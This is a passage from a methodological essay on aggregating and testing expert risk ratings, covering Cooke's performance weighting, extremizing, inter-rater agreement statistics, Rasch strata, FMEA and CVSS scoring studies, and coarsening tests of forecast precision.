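So far, every rater has counted equally. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst gives more weight to experts who do better on calibration questions. For each question, an expert gives three values. An expert asked how many AI incidents a database will record next quarter might answer 40, 70 and 150, meaning that they see a 5% chance of 40 or fewer, a 50% chance of 70 or fewer, and a 95% chance of 150 or fewer.

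The three values create four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, compares these expected shares with the observed ones:

D = 2N × Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

statistical accuracy = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least D

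N is the number of questions, pₖ is the expected share in interval k, and sₖ is the observed share. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The chi-square distribution gives the approximate chance that a well-calibrated expert's observed shares would be at least this far from the expected shares.

With ten questions, an expert scores 0.83 if the four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, 0.10 if they contain 2, 3, 3 and 2, and about 0.002 if they contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. The last score is so low because six of the ten true answers would be very unlikely to fall outside the expert's 90% ranges if those ranges were right.

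An expert could get a good score just by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also measures information:

information = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval k takes up. For a percentage between 0 and 100, values of 40, 50 and 60 give about 1.15, and values of 30, 50 and 70 give 0.55. The analyst averages this over the questions, and then calculates each expert's weight:

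weight = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy is at least α; otherwise 0

The analyst divides the weights by their total and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. The analyst chooses the cut-off α that gives this combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. Suppose three experts have statistical accuracies of 0.83, 0.10 and 0.002, and information of 0.55, 1.15 and 1.15. With no cut-off, their weights are about 79%, 20% and 0.4%, so the third expert, who is the most overconfident, has almost no influence.

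Small differences in the scores shouldn't be taken too seriously. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two imaginary experts who give the same 90% ranges for ten questions. One also gets four middle values exactly right but scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83, because an answer equal to the middle value counts as below it. Hanea and Nane wouldn't call either expert better calibrated, yet the weighting formula could give the second roughly twice the influence of the first.

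### Do the weights help on new questions?

Cooke's performance weights tend to look good on the questions used to calculate them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen tested the method on other questions by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and using them to predict the missing answer. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of his 14 studies. Chance would produce a result at least that good about 21% of the time.

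Colson and Cooke reply that removing single questions is unfair to performance weights. They imagine two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail and then tries to predict it, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse when a head is removed, so the test repeatedly shifts weight towards the expert who gave the removed result the lower probability.

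Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, instead split the questions in half, calculated weights on one half and tested them on the other. Performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least 20 wins about once in 200 tries. (Cooke gives a probability of 0.0012, which is the figure for at least 21.)

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) ran a larger test in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, covering 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They calculated performance weights from 80% of a study's questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for the different ways of dividing the questions (45 ways for a study with ten questions). Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 5 million tries.

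The combined score multiplies statistical accuracy by information. On the new questions, average statistical accuracy was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). The performance-weighted forecasts still had the higher combined score because they were more precise, and the resulting gain in information outweighed the loss of accuracy.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times, creating artificial experts with no consistent skill. If skill made no difference, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, and performance weights would help little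 in those.

This is good evidence that the method works in general, though its inventor took part in most of the testing. It's weaker evidence for the weights in any particular study. In one study of melting ice sheets, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero to 100% depending on which questions the analyst used. Hemming and colleagues, who applied the classical model to the Great Barrier Reef estimates, concluded that performance weights can help but that nobody can guarantee this in advance.

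Even when experts are weighted equally, the result depends on what the analyst averages. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Averaging their probability distributions keeps both possibilities. In a food safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the right answer was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

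Across 570 such predictions, averaging the middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the performance-weighted one. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 46% and 65%, but the error fell by about 32% and 39%.

### What performance weights can't do for a rating scale

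The classical model works with quantities or probabilities, so the analyst can't apply it to a bare "high" or "4". Nearly all its applications use continuous quantities, according to Hanea and Nane. The version for probabilities is rarely used and needs many more calibration questions. They also recommend asking calibration questions in the same format as the real ones. A panel that wants performance weights should therefore ask for three values for the number of deaths, and convert the combined distribution into levels afterwards. Even this is awkward when the answer can only be a small whole number, such as 0 or 1 major attacks, because an expert can't name a value below zero.

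Performance weights may also favour experts who are worse at telling scenarios apart. Cooke's reply to Clemen describes two imaginary forecasters who each make 1,000 rain forecasts, spread evenly over ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above 50%. Cooke prefers the first because the second's probabilities are badly wrong. But the second has a resolution of 0.25, the highest possible, while the first has 0.0825. An organiser who wants to know whether a panel can rank scenarios would learn much more from the second forecaster, whose probabilities are easy to relabel.

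Equal weights are a sensible default for choosing the number of levels. An organiser who also needs good estimates of uncertainty can try performance weights if there are enough calibration questions. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15.

### Making combined probabilities more extreme

When experts rate probabilities, their average can be too cautious. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and five experts each have one independent piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all five pieces would say nearly 99%. If the experts had all read the same report, 70% would be right.

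Extremizing corrects this caution by moving the average further from 50%:

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average probability, and a is a number above 1. With a = 2, 60% becomes 69% and 70% becomes 84%. The analyst can choose a by testing different values on past questions. The value should be close to 1 if the experts share most of their information.

For rare catastrophes, this formula can move the probability in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and the experts' evidence raises their average to 1%. With a = 2, the formula turns 1% into about 0.01%, although the evidence pointed upwards. Measuring the change from the base rate avoids this:

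new odds = base odds × (average odds / base odds)ᵃ

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. With a = 2, the result becomes about 9%. This large change depends on an assumption about how much evidence the experts share, and there are no past outcomes for AI catastrophes to check it against.

If the analyst uses the same formula, base rate and value of a for every scenario, extremizing the averages never changes the order of the scenarios. Tied scenarios also stay tied, so the same scenarios remain grouped together and resolution stays the same. The order can change if the analyst extremizes each expert's answer before averaging. For example, answers of 99% and 41% for one scenario average 70%, just above two answers of 69% for another. After extremizing each answer with a = 2, the averages are 66% and 83%.

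## Measuring reliability when the number of levels changes

The analyst can measure how well the raters agree using the panel's first ratings, which each rater gave alone. Comparing two scales this way is hard because most agreement statistics change with the number of levels, even when the raters are equally accurate on both scales.

### The same raters on five and ten levels

The table below uses the earlier model in which true values follow a bell curve and the levels are evenly spaced. Two raters judge a very large number of scenarios on five levels and then on ten, and each rater's noise is 0.5 both times.

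| Statistic | What it measures | Five levels | Ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often both raters choose the same level | 48% | 27% |
| Agreement within one level | How often they are at most one level apart | 92% | 64% |
| Kappa | Exact agreement beyond chance | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | Agreement beyond chance, with part credit for near misses | 0.57 | 0.56 |
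| Weighted kappa, quadratic | The same, with more credit for near misses | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | How far disagreement falls below its chance level, for any number of raters and with gaps in the data | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Intraclass correlation | Share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenarios | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Depending on the row, an organiser could conclude that ten levels are much worse, about the same or slightly better.

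The same problem affects rules for consensus. Suppose a panel counts a rating as agreeing if it is within one level of the median. If the median is 3 on a five-level scale, ratings of 2, 3 and 4 agree, so someone who picks levels at random agrees 60% of the time. If the median is 6 on a ten-level scale, ratings of 5, 6 and 7 agree, and the random rate falls to 30%. Widening the rule to two levels raises it to 50%, and widening it to three raises it to 70%, so no version on ten levels is exactly as strict as the original.

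### Correcting for chance

Kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach if each used the levels as often as they do now, but without looking at the scenarios:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the five-level example, chance agreement is 21%, so kappa is (0.48 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33.

Kappa can be very low when nearly all the ratings are the same. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants judged whether an AI system's answer would have influenced their own decision. Their ratings matched in 91.7% of cases, but kappa was −0.028, slightly worse than chance. A risk panel could easily get a similar result. If two raters both call the same 92 of 100 scenarios "low" and each calls a different four of the other eight "high", they agree 92% of the time. Chance agreement is 92.3%, so kappa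 is about −0.04. The raters may still be competent, since kappa can be this low simply because the scenarios differ so little.

Kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives part credit instead. MedCalc's *Inter-rater agreement*, an online calculator, offers two sets of weights, where i is the distance between two ratings and k is the number of levels:

linear weight = 1 − i / (k − 1)

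quadratic weight = 1 − i² / (k − 1)²

A one-level disagreement gets a linear credit of 0.75 on five levels and 0.89 on ten. The quadratic credit is 0.94 on five levels and 0.99 on ten. Chance agreement also gets more credit on the longer scale, which is why linear weighted kappa hardly changes in the table. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, report that quadratic weighted kappa should rise with the number of levels under a broad variety of conditions, while linear weighted kappa seems less sensitive. A reported "weighted kappa of 0.78" is therefore hard to compare with other results unless the paper states the weights and the number of levels.

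### Two versions of the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation has several versions, and mixing them up can affect the result more than the choice of scale does. In the earlier training example, Ann rated everything two levels higher than Ben. The version for absolute agreement counts this difference as error, while the version for consistency ignores it. The consistency version is usually better for comparing scales with different numbers of levels, as long as everyone rates every scenario.

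The analyst also has to say whether the figure describes one rater or an average. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored AI systems' answers to questions about back surgery. For patient safety, the intraclass correlation was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.49 for the average of three. The two are related by a formula that assumes independent errors:

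reliability of the average = nR / (1 + (n − 1) × R)

Here R is the reliability of one rater, and n is the number of raters. An organiser who compared one rater using five levels with the average of three raters using ten levels would mistake the effect of the extra raters for an effect of the longer scale.

### An influential simulation

In *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (1985), Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer simulated pairs of raters on scales of 2 to 100 levels, with 200 cases per run and 10,000 runs per condition. They measured reliability with an intraclass correlation equivalent to quadratic weighted kappa. Reliability rose steeply from two levels to three, kept rising up to seven, and then barely changed. With 60% exact agreement, it was 0.54 on seven levels and 0.59 on a hundred. They concluded that about seven levels are enough when an investigator has no better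 guide.

But Cicchetti and colleagues held exact agreement at 30%, 50%, 60% or 70% however many levels the scale had. In practice, the same two people pick the same level less often on a longer scale. Exact agreement between the raters in the table above fell from 48% to 27% when the number of levels doubled, and nobody would expect two people to pick the same level out of a hundred 60% of the time. The simulation therefore compares different raters, with far more precise ones on the longer scales.

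The published figures also closely match a simple formula:

reliability = 1 − (1 − A) × k / (k − 1)

A is exact agreement and k is the number of levels. The formula holds when a miss is equally likely to land on any other level, so that a rater who misses a 6 is as likely to say 1 as 5. With A at 0.6, it gives 0.20 for two levels, 0.40 for three, 0.53 for seven and 0.60 for a hundred. The curve flattens at around seven because k / (k − 1) approaches 1, regardless of how many levels people can tell apart. Seven may still be a sensible number, but this simulation is weak evidence for it.

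Cicchetti and colleagues also describe a 1979 study of real psychiatric assessments by Remington, Tyrer and others. Symptom ratings were as reliable on a three-level scale as on a two-level scale or a scale from 0 to 100. Cicchetti and colleagues suspect that this result applies only to the study's sample.

### A fair comparison

To compare a five-level scale fairly with a ten-level one, the organiser has the same raters judge the same scenarios on both, in sessions a week or two apart. Half the raters, chosen at random, start with five levels and the other half with ten. Otherwise practice would improve the ratings on the second scale, or boredom would worsen them. The organiser also repeats some scenarios within each session without telling the raters.

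The analyst can merge the ten-level ratings into five before calculating anything, but only if the anchors line up, so that levels 7 and 8 of the long scale, for example, together cover exactly what level 4 covers on the short one. In the model, the merged ratings have 48% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.33, the same as ratings made directly on a five-level scale, because the raters' noise is the same on both scales. If a real panel's merged ratings had 40% exact agreement instead of 48%, the longer scale would probably have made its raters noisier.

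Merging levels can't show whether the finer distinctions are repeatable. To test that, the analyst takes the cases in which two raters chose the same merged level and counts how often they also chose the same half of it. Guessing would produce agreement about 50% of the time. The raters in the model agree only 57% of the time, because their noise (0.5) is larger than the width of a fine level (0.4). Detecting a difference this small requires about 400 independent cases. Pairs of raters from one panel aren't independent, so the analyst needs the resampling method used for known-order pairs.

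### How many groups the ratings can separate

Reliability can be converted into an estimate of how many groups of scenarios the ratings can separate. The method comes from Rasch analysis, a family of statistical models that place scenarios, raters and levels on one common scale. Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Reliability and Separation* (1996) defines the separation index G:

R = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

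G = √(R / (1 − R)) = true standard deviation / error standard deviation

If the scenarios' true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the error is 0.5, R is 0.8 and G is 2. The number of distinguishable groups, or strata, is then:

strata = (4G + 1) / 3

Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Number of Person or Item Strata* explains where this formula comes from. The difference between two measurements has a standard error √2 times that of each measurement, so two scenarios must be 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors apart to differ at the usual 5% level. The formula rounds this up and places the centres of neighbouring groups 3 standard errors apart. It covers the range from two standard deviations below the mean to two above, which is 4G standard errors wide, and puts the outermost centres one standard error inside each end. That leaves 4G − 2 standard errors between the first and last centres,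 enough for (4G − 2) / 3 + 1 = (4G + 1) / 3 groups.

| Reliability | G | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.98 | 7.0 | 9.7 |

A rater using a ten-level scale with a reliability of 0.80 can sort scenarios into only about three groups. Sorting them into ten would require a reliability of about 0.98.

The organiser may still have reason to offer more than three levels, because a rating can carry some information even when it doesn't separate scenarios into clearly different groups. In the model with noise of 0.5, moving from three levels to five raises the correlation with the true values from 0.80 to about 0.855. The formula is more useful for limiting what readers conclude than for choosing the number of levels. If the ratings separate only three groups, the difference between a scenario rated 7 and one rated 8 doesn't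 justify spending money.

The number also depends on several assumptions:

- The true values follow a bell curve, and extreme ratings reflect extreme scenarios. Winsteps' *Reliability*, a help page for Rasch software, recommends using G itself when extreme ratings may be accidents. At a reliability of 0.80, that gives two groups instead of three.
- The error is about the same size everywhere on the scale. Experts may in fact judge familiar frauds much more accurately than unfamiliar catastrophes.
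- The scenarios are typical of those the panel will rate later. If they are all fairly severe, with a true standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the same raters' reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.50. An organiser can raise the figure just by adding a few trivial scenarios and a few apocalyptic ones.
- The raters work as independent experts. Winsteps warns that if they act as "scoring machines", counting their ratings separately is like scanning the same exam paper twice and claiming a more reliable test.

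With many raters, the formula can produce more strata than there are items being measured. In an example from Winsteps, an analysis of 3 criteria produced 32 strata. Each criterion had so many ratings that the measurement errors were tiny, so the range could have held 32 distinguishable groups.

A panel's average can also separate more groups than one rater can. If each of 25 raters has a reliability of 0.80 and their errors are independent, G rises from 2 to 10, which is enough to separate nearly 14 groups. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, as in the previous section's example, the 25 raters are equivalent to about 4.3 independent ones, and their average separates about six groups. The analyst can't tell from the ratings alone which case applies.

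### Levels that raters avoid, overuse or skip

A single coefficient can hide problems with particular levels, so the analyst should also count how often raters used each level. If nobody chose 1, 2 or 10 on a ten-level scale, the panel used only seven levels. Including a few scenarios written to belong at the ends of the scale shows whether raters were avoiding those levels or had no scenarios that fit them.

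Heaping is the opposite problem, where raters put too many scenarios on a few favourite levels. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, for example, favoured multiples of ten. On a ten-level scale, a panel might give 45 fours, 150 fives and 50 sixes. Perhaps most of the scenarios rated 5 really were fives, but some raters may have used 5 to mean "don't know". If they did, other raters' scores for those scenarios will probably be widely scattered.

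Heaping, the clustering of ratings on round numbers, can raise exact agreement without any improvement in judgement. Two people who use a scale from 0 to 100 but answer only in multiples of ten will agree about as often as they would on an 11-level scale, which looks high for a scale with 101 levels. Heaping also makes it risky to merge levels. If the analyst splits such a scale at 20, 40, 60 and 80, all the ratings of exactly 60 fall on a boundary, and the analyst has to use an arbitrary rule to assign them to a level.

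Rasch analysis can detect a subtler problem called disordered thresholds. A threshold is the severity at which raters are equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring levels. Normally the threshold between 5 and 6 is lower than the one between 6 and 7, and 6 is the most likely rating at severities between the two. Suppose instead that the first threshold is at 1.0 and the second at 0.4. At a severity of 0.7, halfway between them, raters who choose one of these three levels will pick 5 about 36% of the time, 6 about 27% and 7 about 36%. Level 6 is not the most likely choice at any severity.

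Level 6 could still be meaningful if scenarios rated 6 are worse on average than those rated 5 and milder than those rated 7. It may simply cover a narrow range of severity, or raters may seldom choose it. To check, the analyst can group scenarios by the level one rater gave them, then average the other raters' ratings for each group. If the averages don't rise from 5 to 6 to 7, merging level 6 with a neighbour will probably lose no information.

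### Ten-level scores in hospitals

Hospitals and manufacturers have used ten-level risk scales for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), two teams from two hospitals in the same English health trust separately analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The first team's risk priority numbers ranged from 12 to 168 and the second's from 32 to 576. For the 17 shared failures, the first team's numbers added up to 1,165 and the second's to 4,518.

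Moderate disagreements on each scale can produce such a large gap. If one team's three scores are each about 1.6 times the other's, the products differ by a factor of four. But a hospital that acted on every failure with a product of 168 or more would have dealt with 3 failures using the first team's scores and 34 using the second's. The teams' lists of the five worst failures also had no overlap, so the disagreement wasn't only a matter of one team scoring more harshly.

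Shebl suggests that the ten-level scale may have contributed to the discrepancies, since it leaves more room for them than a shorter one. That's plausible, but no team used a shorter scale, so we can't test it with the study's data. The teams also had different members (one included a laboratory manager, the other included four pharmacists). Each team discussed its scores and gave only one joint score, so we can't separate individual noise from a difference in outlook. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Ashley and Armitage (2010) compared individual team members' scores and found that they varied considerably.

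The product of the three scores looks finer than the judgements behind it. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scores can produce only 120 different products, so 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. Among the failures they could match to reported incidents, most severity scores were between 5 and 7. The effect of a one-level disagreement also depends on the other two scores. If severity is 3 and the other scores are both 8, raising severity to 4 takes the product from 192 to 256. If severity is 8 and the other scores are 3 and 8, raising severity to 9 takes the product from 192 to only 216. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes a related paper in which the same three researchers complain of "an unwarranted impression of objectivity and precision".

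Ten-level scoring is still common, but its users often discard the evidence needed to check its reliability. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure separately and then resolved their differences with the team. They did not formally record how often or how far they had disagreed, although writing down the first scores would have taken almost no effort.

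### A software score with one decimal place

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws in software on a scale of 101 possible values, from 0.0 to 10.0. Users answer eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs a victim's help, each with two to four possible answers. A formula turns the answers into a score, which falls into one of five severity levels, from "none" to "critical".

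In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two they hadn't seen. Of these people, 68% gave at least one flaw a different severity level the second time. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed level. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, which looks more like noise than a general change of mind. If people can't repeat one of five levels more reliably than this, the decimal place in a CVSS score is false precision for flaws of this kind.

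Users may score ordinary flaws more consistently than this, because Wunder and colleagues chose flaws that experienced users had found difficult. For the follow-up, they picked some that had been scored especially inconsistently in the first survey. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. The inconsistency seems to come largely from unclear questions. For every flaw tested, users split roughly 60 to 40 on whether it affects resources beyond the vulnerable component. One participant compared asking ten people to getting "10 coin tosses". Another admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score, so even a fixed formula didn't always stop people from working backwards from a hunch.

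The study also shows how the assumed distance between levels can change a coefficient. One CVSS question has four ordered answers: network, adjacent, local and physical. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% of users chose "network" and 30% chose "local". For another flaw, about 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent". Finn's coefficient, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance of random choices, was 0.33 for the Chrome flaw and 0.75 for the other. Random choices among four equally spaced levels have a variance of 1.25. A 70–30 split has a variance of 0.84 if the two answers are two levels apart and 0.21 if they are neighbours, so the coefficient for the same split can be either 0.33 or 0.83.

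### When everyone makes the same mistake

Wunder and colleagues also asked users what the "availability" question in CVSS covers. According to the official documents, it covers the performance and operation of the affected component, but not its data. Only 74 of the 196 users chose that answer, while 112 thought it covered data as well. Two users picked at random would both be right in about 14% of cases and would share this wrong reading in about 33%. A panel of those 112 users would agree perfectly on what the question means, and hidden repeats wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each user could make it every time.

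The two hospital teams also missed a common problem. Shebl and colleagues checked three years of the trust's incident reports and found 22 relevant incidents with the two antibiotics. The most common kind, with 7 reports, was a dose that staff had failed to give, which neither team had listed.

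## Testing finer levels against outcomes

Mistakes that a whole panel shares, like the missed doses, can be found only by comparing the ratings with what happened. An analyst can test a finer scale this way by merging its levels into fewer ones and measuring how much accuracy is lost. If merging ten levels into five loses no accuracy, the outcomes give no reason to keep all ten.

### The coarsening test step by step

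The test needs past ratings with known outcomes and a probability for each rating. In their study of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, Friedman and colleagues proceeded roughly like this:

1. Calculate the Brier score of the original forecasts on each question.
2. Divide the range from 0% to 100% into a smaller number of levels, and replace every forecast with the midpoint of its level. If a forecast lies exactly on a boundary, choose the direction at random.
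3. Score the rounded forecasts, and express the change as a percentage of the original score.
4. Test whether the changes are reliably above zero across all the questions.
5. Repeat with more levels until the loss is no longer detectable.

For example, a forecast of 60% for an event that happens scores 0.16. Rounding to three equal levels changes the forecast to 50%, which scores 0.25, or 56% worse. But if the event doesn't happen, rounding improves the score from 0.36 to 0.25. A single forecast therefore can't show whether the extra precision helps, so the analyst needs to average the scores of many forecasts.

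Friedman and colleagues had 888,328 forecasts but treated them as 380 observations, one per question, because all the forecasts on a question share the same outcome. Anyone analysing a risk panel's ratings has to do the same. If 25 raters judge 100 scenarios, there are 2,500 ratings but only 100 outcomes, and recruiting more raters doesn't increase the number of outcomes.

### What merging cost the forecasters

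The data came from people who had each made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. This table shows how much worse their Brier scores became, with the mean loss across questions first and the median in brackets:

| Group | Mean Brier score | 7 equal levels | 3 levels | 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
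| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

All these losses were statistically significant except the 1.9% mean for all forecasters and the 0.2% median for untrained individuals. Using three levels clearly lost information even for the weakest group, but using seven kept nearly all of it for everyone except the superforecasters.

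The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their original scores were so close to zero. If a superforecaster gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, using seven equal levels changes the 1% to about 7% and raises the score from 0.0001 to 0.0051. The new score is about fifty times worse, but the absolute loss is only 0.005. The medians are a better guide to the loss on a typical question.

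Friedman and colleagues also tried the seven levels that the US Director of National Intelligence recommended in 2015, which include narrow levels for probabilities of 5% or less and 95% or more. The superforecasters' mean loss fell from 40.4% to 6.1%, and their median loss from 10.2% to 1.7%. Both scales have seven levels, so the whole improvement came from moving the boundaries.

Most of the superforecasters' loss on the equal levels came from the two ends. Rounding worsened their scores by 85.8% on average for forecasts in the top and bottom levels, but by only 1.8% in the middle one. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median score by 0.5%. Presumably some of them had said 0% or 100% too readily, and rounding to 7% or 93% reduced the penalty for overconfidence.

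This is a weakness of the test, because a scale can lose information and still score better if its calibration improves. To separate the two effects, the analyst can give each level, fine or coarse, the event rate it had in an earlier set of scenarios. The coarse scale then can't score better just by making overconfident people more cautious.

The Brier score is also barely sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Suppose half the scenarios on a level have a 1% chance of happening and the other half have a 1-in-10,000 chance. Grouping them together, rather than on separate levels, lowers resolution by only about 0.000025, even though scenarios in one half are a hundred times more likely than those in the other. The distinction would probably look worthless in a coarsening test, but anyone deciding which catastrophe to prepare for would want to keep it. Logarithmic scoring is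 more sensitive here, but it gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens, so Friedman and colleagues had to change such forecasts to 1% before using it.

### How many levels the forecasters could use

Friedman and colleagues then found, for each question, the smallest number of levels at which the median loss was no longer significantly above zero. This number averaged 6.1 over 375 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and was more than seven on 42% of them.

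They did the same for individual forecasters, which produced the average of 11.3 levels for superforecasters. Most people managed far fewer. Their regression implies about 3.6 levels for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster. AI risk experts may or may not resemble superforecasters, so the higher number may not apply to the panel.

An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning was associated with about 0.66 extra levels, after controlling for accuracy and the number of questions answered. For an average man working alone, that is the difference between roughly 3.0 levels and 3.7. Working in a team added about 0.38 levels. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference.

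The number of questions people answered mattered more than training. Those who answered one standard deviation more questions than average could use 1.15 more levels. They may have improved with practice, but having more forecasts also makes smaller losses detectable, and Friedman and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The figures of 3.6 and 11.3 are therefore the number of levels that could be shown to matter with the data each person supplied, and both would probably be higher with ten times the data.

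### How far this carries over

The average forecast looked only 76 days ahead. To check whether easy short-term questions explained the results, Friedman and colleagues excluded 109,240 very confident forecasts made in the last two weeks of a question. They divided the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead they looked, and found broadly similar losses in each. But no question ran for many years, so we can't tell whether fine levels stay useful over the decades that some AI scenarios cover.

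Everybody also answered in percentages, and the researchers merged the answers into coarser levels afterwards. They argue that this is a fair comparison, because someone who chooses the phrase "very likely" must already have decided where their judgement falls on the number line. That seems reasonable for testing whether rounding a finished judgement loses information, but it doesn't show how people would answer if they were given a different scale. If a hundred levels make raters noisier than seven do, the extra noise is already in the original forecasts, and merging them can't show how well the same people would have done with seven. To find that out, an organiser has to assign the scales at random.

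### When the loss is too small to detect

Gregory Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that if a set of forecasts contains information, rounding them should lose some of it, even if the loss is too small to pass a significance test. He therefore thinks analysts are wrong to conclude, as they often do, that extra digits are meaningless once the loss from dropping them is no longer statistically significant.

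He points out that the last digit can be useful even if nobody can reliably tell 42% from 43%. Events given 43% only need to happen slightly more often than events given 42%. Someone who wavers between 10% and 15% but leans towards 10% might say 12%, and rounding that to 10% loses how they weighed the two.

The losses also fit his explanation. They grow as the levels get coarser and as the forecasters get better, as we'd expect if weaker forecasters also lose a little from fine rounding but the data are too noisy to show it. The rival explanation, that each person has a fixed set of probabilities and merely switches randomly among them, is harder to believe.

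Lewis is right that an undetected loss isn't zero, but coarser numbers don't always score worse. Rounding can improve the scores of overconfident people, as it did for the median extreme forecast. Lewis is also writing about what to do with an estimate someone already has. His reasoning supports keeping the digits a rater has volunteered, but it doesn't show that a panel should offer more levels, which also means writing more anchors and risking more noise.

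His alternative to rounding would suit a risk panel well. A forecaster can keep the 12% and add how much it would probably change with more work, for example by 6 percentage points after another five hours. An expert could similarly rate a scenario 7 and say that a day of reading might change the rating to anything from 5 to 9. The reader then gets the best guess and, separately, an indication of how firm it is, whereas rounding mixes the two.

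### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding has other problems as a test. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (niplav, 2023) shows that in small data sets the score can rise and fall as the levels get coarser, because rounding by chance moves some forecasts closer to the right answer. Very coarse rounding turns every forecast into 50%, so good and bad forecasters get the same score.

niplav proposes adding random noise to the forecasts instead. The analyst converts each probability into log-odds, adds a random amount, converts it back and scores the result, then repeats this many times. Log-odds treat the step from 99% to 99.9% as a large one, which suits rare risks. The score now falls smoothly as the noise grows, and the amount of noise that makes it noticeably worse is meant to show how precise the forecasts were.

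Unfortunately, the smooth curve says nothing about whether the forecasts contain information. The logarithmic score niplav uses can be written as a penalty:

penalty = ln(1 + eˣ) − y × x

Here x is the log-odds, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The noise averages zero, so on average it leaves the second term unchanged. It makes the first term worse, but that term doesn't contain y. The average damage therefore depends only on the forecasts and the amount of noise, and would be the same if every outcome were reversed.

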